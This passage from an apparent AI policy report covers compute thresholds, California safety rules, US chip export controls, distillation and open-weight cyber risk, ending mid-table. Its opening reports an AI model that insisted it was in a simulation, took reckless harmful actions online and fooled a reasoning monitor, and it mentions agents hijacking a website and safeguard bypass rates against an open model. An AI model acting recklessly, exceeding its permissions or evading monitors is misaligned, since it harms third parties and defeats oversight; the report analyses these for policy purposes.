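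Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident and edited what the model could see. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to cause harm to finish a task.

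### Safeguards that nobody can yet guarantee

Anthropic does not know how to reliably remove these tendencies or test for them with confidence. Its checks before release did not show how severe the problem was. It has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

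Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other incident as serious, but it offers limited reassurance because Claude might have been misled in the same way.

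If a law required developers to prove that a model would never act recklessly outside its instructions, Anthropic could not honestly say that it complied. It says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. Lawmakers could forbid the training or use of such models until someone solves the problem, or they could require measures that are already possible, such as isolation, live monitoring and prompt reporting. These measures are much easier to enforce, but they leave the underlying behaviour unchanged. Anthropic supports slowing frontier development in a coordinated and verifiable way to give safety research time to catch up.

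### When rivals set the standard

A company that knows how to do more than the law requires may still not want to do so alone. Suppose a thorough check of all test environments delays a new model by two months. A company that runs the check voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that does not. If the law requires the check from both, neither gains an advantage. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to do no more than the legal minimum, even if it would welcome a higher one.

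SB 53 sets a low minimum because it lets each company set its own safety standard. A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. CSIS finds the same pattern across American states, where the stricter bills failed and the ones that passed mostly match what companies already do.

There is some evidence that voluntary commitments weaken over time. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers came close, according to KQED. Competition is a plausible reason, though the companies may also have decided that the promises were badly designed. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls.

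Competition also discourages honesty about accidents. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had had none or had not reported them. Even OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. Pho writes that in September, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

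### California's November proposals

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later, the state released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its proposals are recommendations so far. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

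The report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards for all AI developers. These standards would cover models below 10^26 FLOP and give careful companies some protection from less careful rivals in California. They could also burden very small developers, depending on their content. The governor's announcement refers to independent oversight for "powerful" models in particular, so California may still need a compute threshold, or something like it, to decide which developers have heavier duties.

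Independent testing and verification would apply during training, development and deployment, so unreleased models would be examined too. California has recently passed laws on independent verification organisations and on a register of AI auditors, which could help supply the testers. But outside testing carries its own risks. An outside partner built all the environments in Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a separate accident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. Any testing mandate should therefore set containment standards for the testers as well.

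The report also calls for wider incident reporting and for verified procedures that developers can use to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In the Hugging Face case, such an order would probably have come too late, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Officials might have had time to act if OpenAI had reported the irregular activity when it first noticed it in May, so the shutdown power depends on incident reporting.

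The last proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the state defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The phrase "without human input" will need careful drafting, because a company could keep one employee to approve each step and say that the cap did not apply, even if AI systems did nearly all the work. The report also recommends transparency about automated AI research, which would at least let officials see how much humans contributed.

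### Whether the threshold or the duties failed

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is only a first filter. On this view, if California chose the right companies but required too little of them, it should change the duties and keep the threshold.

This reply is largely right about the Hugging Face incident. As far as anyone knows, the threshold had identified OpenAI, and the failure was in the definition of a reportable incident. The reply does not help with models below the threshold, because the threshold has failed to select them. It also does not help where nobody knows how to build or test the safeguard, because choosing the right company to examine is of limited use if the examination cannot find the problem.

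Lawmakers also negotiate the threshold and the duties together. SB 53 passed in part because its duties were light. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that later rules can build on. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but the most important evidence of the summer reached the public because Hugging Face and the developers chose to publish it.

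A threshold based on training compute also applies to a model regardless of how it is used, but the danger in these incidents depended on how developers were using the models. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. Mythos 5 had the same training compute with its filters on or off, so a compute threshold would treat both cases the same. To cover the dangerous case, a law would need a duty that begins when a developer removes a model's filters and gives it hacking tools, even if the developer believes the model is cut off from the internet.

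## Chip export controls and how much they hold back

California can do little to enforce its law against a laboratory in Beijing, so the United States constrains Chinese developers mainly by limiting the chips they can get. It imposed its first broad controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since, both to tighten them and to let sales resume.

### How the rules define a restricted chip

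The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the Commerce Department that administers export controls, defines restricted chips by their performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, since the chip processes those twice as fast.

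The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could use them together.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted both measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The top class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower class starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The table shows how these limits apply to some Nvidia chips.

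| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Top |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Top |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Just below the lower class |

The seller has to apply for the licence. Under the 2023 rule, BIS normally refused applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and normally approved them for a wider group of countries that also needed licences. A company headquartered in China counts as Chinese wherever it operates, so it can't avoid the rule by taking delivery in Singapore. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence.

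Controls on chips alone would leave China free to make its own. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes restrictions on advanced chips, on the tools for designing and making them, and on the components needed to build those tools. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also required Americans to get a licence before supporting certain chip production in China. The United States then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking tools closer to its own. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

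These layers have gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on the restricted list and could still buy American tools. Some experts also told the Service that Huawei had its AI chips made at factories that BIS knew about but had not listed.

### Reversals on sales to China

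The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and so covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20.

In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, then approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. It also rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. Once the H20 was available again, China's government raised security concerns about the chip.

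In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. A seller may ship China at most half the number of chips it ships to American customers, and exports may not delay American orders. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

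The government also takes a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains why this may be illegal. Export control law forbids fees for licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue, since the government could respond by refusing their licences.

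A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China as of 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Introl's *The H200 Paradox*, a weak source because it is a post by a data-centre services company, reports Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s. Those chips would have about twice as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The same post reports that a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block such sales.

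### The remote-access rule of November 2026

While officials argued about shipments to China, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries, along with models too advanced to ship to China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy thousands of Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing that could not have imported them.

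The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.

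Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,800 each. At the efficiency Meta achieved when training Llama, 760 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small models and ordinary research, but not enough to train a leading model in a useful time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the duty to data centres that already have their chips. If one starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future supplies. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products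 and posts.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supply. Another provision makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have foreign factories make advanced chips for them.

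The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

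Enforcement will depend heavily on what suppliers and data centres know about their customers. The rule requires them to investigate who owns and controls each customer, but a supplier who didn't know about a prohibited use may not be liable. The Congressional Research Service had already identified this knowledge test as a weakness in the controls on shipments.

The first reported effect came within days, when Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow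 to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing. This is one company's worst-case forecast, and BIS may still grant some licences, but it suggests that Moonshot has relied heavily on rented chips to develop its models.

### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than OpenAI alone could use. The Chinese figure leaves out chips rented abroad, so it understates what developers such as Moonshot could use.

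The estimated 100,000 or more Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be about a tenth of what Chinese companies owned a year later, a larger share than they would be of the world's total. Prosecutors have dealt with only part of this trade. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* mentions enforcement action over $160 million of smuggled chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, or one-twentieth of the 2024 estimate. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot has been accused of using restricted Nvidia hardware to develop its Kimi K3 model.

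Chinese production is growing. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. However, that share could rise just because foreign sales fell, and Nvidia's official sales in China had paused. High-bandwidth memory is still a bottleneck. In 2025, China reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on this memory, which suggests that Chinese factories could not yet supply enough.

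The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought. Their effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear. Of the AI compute installed since 2022, about seven times as much has gone to the United States as to China. Compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer with one-seventh as much as its rivals would be about fifteen months behind if only compute mattered. But Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American models.

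The two figures are not strictly comparable, because national totals include chips that no leading developer uses and American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, a difference this large needs explaining. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on fewer projects, use them more efficiently, rent more chips abroad than the totals show, or learn from American models.

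### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

To distil a stronger model, a developer gives it many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains their own model to produce similar answers. Researchers often use this method to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model has already worked out good answers. A model that learns from a good answer of 10,000 tokens gets a correction on every token, rather than the single score that reinforcement learning might give. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, training on a million such answers takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Distillation can't replace pre-training, and the copy usually performs worse than the original, but distillation can greatly reduce the number of experiments a developer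 needs to run.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

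*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports two views of how much distillation, or training on another model's outputs, has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's explanation suits a government that wants its chip controls to look effective, and people close to the Chinese companies have an equally obvious interest in crediting their engineers. Neither side has published a test of how good the Chinese models would be without the outputs of American models.

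Moonshot's forecast gives some support to the second view. If distillation explained most of the company's progress, losing access to chips should not double the time between its releases. Distillation also requires compute, because a developer needs it to train a better model on American models' outputs and to serve that model to customers.

If the American official is right, further chip controls will do little unless American companies also stop Chinese competitors from collecting their models' outputs. If distillation is a minor factor, the remote-access rule should slow Chinese developers noticeably over the next year, and the three-month gap should grow.

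### Whether the controls help or backfire

Supporters argue that the controls preserve an American lead and give the United States something to bargain with. They warn that selling China better chips would make up for what its own factories can't yet produce. The reported orders for 2 million H200s, if accurate, show how quickly this could happen.

Export controls have given the United States bargaining power, but China has its own means of pressure. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in exchange for China's agreement to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Some former officials object to any trade of security controls for commercial concessions.

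Critics reply that the controls speed up the development of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually escape American influence. The controls also cost American toolmakers sales in one of their largest markets, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes the damage as major. CSIS finds Chinese buyers switching to domestic suppliers even for older types of chip, partly to protect themselves against future restrictions. Scarcity also gives developers a strong reason to find methods that need fewer chips. Yu reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems although the company had comparatively little compute.

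In 2014, eight years before the first broad restrictions, China's government set the goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips that they would once have rejected as inferior, which gave Huawei customers and revenue. It is harder to show that the controls made Chinese researchers more efficient, because American developers with plenty of chips have also improved their algorithms rapidly.

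Both sides may be right about different periods. Controls can reduce China's compute for the next few years and also bring forward the date when it no longer needs American chips. Someone who expects the most dangerous advances in AI within those few years has good reason to support controls despite that later effect. The critics have the better case if the contest lasts decades. The repeated reversals are hard to defend on either view, because they gave Chinese companies both warning to find other suppliers and periods of relaxed controls in which to buy more American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the decisions of January 2026 alone sent "mixed signals", because officials reopened H200 sales just as Congress was considering limits on remote access.

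### Denying chips does not add a safeguard

Even a fully effective export control would not require anyone to test a model or protect it against theft. BIS justifies its rules by citing the danger that China will use AI for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. A Chinese developer with fewer chips trains a weaker model or finishes it later, but the model is no safer than an equally capable one trained with more chips.

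The controls could even make AI less safe. A company short of chips may use them to catch up rather than to test its models. Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its protections, because some misuse filters are separate programs that run on the developer's computers. Yu's report also describes the dispute over Moonshot as a threat to the two governments' cooperation on AI, which any joint safety rules would need.

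The best safety argument for the controls is that they give American developers more time for testing. If fewer companies can build the most capable models, American developers can delay a release without losing their lead. But a lead of three months does not allow a long delay, and the export rules do not require American companies to use it for safety, so they could use it to build the next model sooner instead.

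### Supplying chips in return for oversight

A government that controls the chip supply could instead offer chips to developers who accept safeguards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that states regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits with others. They would also coordinate, for instance through chip exports, to stop states outside the agreement from undercutting them.

American rules have already attached conditions to chip exports. A programme that BIS created in 2024 lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if the host country gives assurances that the technology will be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Framework as offering the best chips to those who accepted safety and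 security measures. The H200 rule requires buyers to have physical security and to screen their customers. These conditions mostly protect the hardware or control who uses it, and those in the H200 rule do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

The remote-access rule offers a better opportunity to add such a condition. Suppose a Malaysian data centre applies to rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The chips have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the limit, and could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. BIS could approve the application on condition that the developer tests its model, secures the weights and reports serious incidents. If the developer broke the terms, the data centre could cut off its access the same day. If the chips had been sent to Beijing instead, the United States could only have refused to send more, unless the chips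 could report their location or shut down.

China might well refuse such a bargain. Its government has encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", CSIS reports, and it is unlikely to let American officials inspect its leading laboratories in return for a product it already distrusts. A developer would also have to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, then allowed them again within a few months on terms that concerned money rather than safety. The American government may also find it hard to insist on costly safety tests that reduce sales from which it collects 15% or 25%.

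Conditions are more likely to work in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which want advanced chips and have no comparable domestic suppliers. Their data centres must now show BIS who their customers are, and requiring them to check those customers' safety practices as well would be a modest addition. This would affect Chinese developers only while they rented computing power there, and Huawei's growing chip output gives them a reason to stop.

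## Malicious users who need little compute

Governments can attach conditions to chips only for people who need many. Creating a dangerous capability takes a large training run, but anyone can misuse it just by running the finished model. Malicious actors, including state-linked groups, already use AI tools in cyberattacks, according to company analyses that Bengio and colleagues cite.

### The compute needed to create and to misuse

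The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It is an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so running GLM-5.3 for 100 million tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows that many tokens for one attempt at its long hacking exercises. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, takes about three times as much compute.

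| Activity | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times as much |
| Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 | Up to 10^26 | Up to 10 times as much |
| Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | About 1/50,000 |
| Running GLM-5.3 for 100 million tokens | 6.4 × 10^19 | About 1/160,000 |

The first row is Epoch AI's estimate and the second is Anthropic's statement. The last two are calculations, and they are too high if GLM-5.3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Even so, training Grok 4 took about 8 million times as much compute as one long run of GLM-5.3.

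The difference in price is just as large. Training with 10^26 FLOP cost about $104 million at Clark's 2024 prices. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a more realistic task. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, enough to rent one H100 for about three weeks.

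These prices cover only the technical part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

### Safeguards in downloadable models

A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

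According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the non-profit SaferAI had found similar results with GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

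### From a closed model to cheap hardware

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Within five months, anyone could download a somewhat weaker form of an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries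 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

A model with 320 billion parameters is too big for a home computer because its weights take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte each. But according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If this also holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Its owner would need neither a cloud provider nor any chip that export controls cover.

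### Three months or six to seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by about three months overall. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337 on a broad index of capabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer gap for hacking in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the highest of any open-weight model. The closed models with comparable scores were GPT-5.4, from March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, at 162, according to the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

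Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from timing. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, too late for Lee and Barry to include the model. A gap measured this way also grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and GLM-5.3 would have been about five months behind on its release date.

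The estimates also measure different abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models may therefore lag more on long attacks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer long exercises. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was closer behind on hacking than overall. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but one from December 2025 overall, so it would be unwise to assume that dangerous skills always spread more slowly than general ones.

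The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Raschka's three-month figure also leaves out models that companies use only internally, so the most advanced capabilities may exist for more than three months before they spread. But the gap in hacking seems to be shrinking, since AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

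### Stolen weights

Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could get a capability before anyone published it. The stolen model could be the best the company had, perhaps one it had decided not to release. The thief would also avoid the misuse filters that the company runs separately from the model. Even a large model's weights can fit on one portable drive; those of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

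Compute rules can do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to stop people from downloading weights that are already public. The EU uses a compute threshold to identify developers who must secure their models, and California requires large frontier developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. These duties don't cover a capable model that falls below the threshold, and they cannot help after the weights are stolen. A spy agency might keep a stolen model to itself, which would limit how many people could misuse it. If the thief put it online instead, defenders would have no time to prepare.

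### Why compute rules buy time

Thresholds and export controls affect how many developers can create a new capability, and how soon. As algorithms improve, more developers can afford to create it, and eventually one of them publishes the weights. Anyone with access to a suitable server can then use the capability. Compute rules can therefore delay misuse of the capability but cannot prevent it, and their value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

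Nobody has measured how many months of delay the present rules add. Z.ai and Moonshot produced the leading open-weight models despite American export controls, but they might have done so sooner without the controls. Moonshot reportedly forecast that losing foreign chips could double the time between its releases, which suggests that tighter controls would lengthen the delay. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Lee and Barry's October estimate is at the bottom of that range.

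Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used the first interval to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Defenders with access to closed models still have an advantage, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. But someone still has to repair each flaw and users have to install the update, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn from the repair in the meantime. A few months would also help less against a biological threat, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing software.

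Security experts and AI researchers disagree about how bad the situation is after the interval ends. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries to mean that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. In Lambert's view, this would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks. Lambert's main evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

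A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert, who does not claim to be a security expert, largely stood by the argument but conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. The disclosures do not settle whether the argument is right, because defenders and attackers both use AI to find flaws, and someone is often about to repair a disclosed flaw.

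### Misuse on a large scale

Attackers who want to hit many targets need much more compute. Running GLM-5.3 for 100 million tokens against each of 10,000 targets would take about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At the efficiency Meta achieved in training, 1,000 H100s would need about 18 days to do this. Few criminal groups own that many chips, so they would probably have to rent them, and a cloud provider could then identify them.

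This constrains mass attacks, but it does not stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The 10,000 runs are also independent, so attackers could spread them over several months and several providers. A training run is harder to hide because its chips must communicate closely. Ansari adds that providers can more easily check a few large customers who reserve clusters for long jobs than many customers who send small, automated requests. Even a diligent provider may be unable to tell an attacker from a security team that is testing its own network. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware has no provider to check them.

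### The case for open weights

If compute rules cannot stop misuse of published models, one response is to restrict publication. AISI warns of irreversible risks from open weights, but also lists benefits that such restrictions would limit. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to the weights.

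Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Both sides of the debate over open models cite security. Z.ai says advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source software developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Closed-model companies have warned against publishing models that are very good at hacking, but they also have a commercial interest in fewer free competitors. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine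 work.

Open weights also protect against concentrated power. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June, customers all over the world lost them the same night. No company or government could have taken the models from people who had their own copies. For the same reason, a dangerous open model cannot be withdrawn, so it is hard to remove the risk without losing the protection.

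The case for openness is strongest for the many models that add little to what attackers can already do. It is weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because delaying its release would preserve most of the benefits. Z.ai accepted this in principle when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, although defenders had months under Project Glasswing. A longer delay would reduce the commercial advantage of a company like Z.ai, since closed models would improve during it. The United States could require a longer delay from American developers, but it has little power to impose one on a company in Beijing.

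## Checking how chips are used

Most rules on compute rely on companies' own reports, and American officials often lose track of a chip once an exporter has shipped it. Verification, in which an outside party does the checking, has four steps: counting the chips, locating them, learning what they are doing, and confirming that their owner has declared everything. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level techniques by readiness, and the table gives the ratings for the main ones.

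| Step | Technique | Who would run it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
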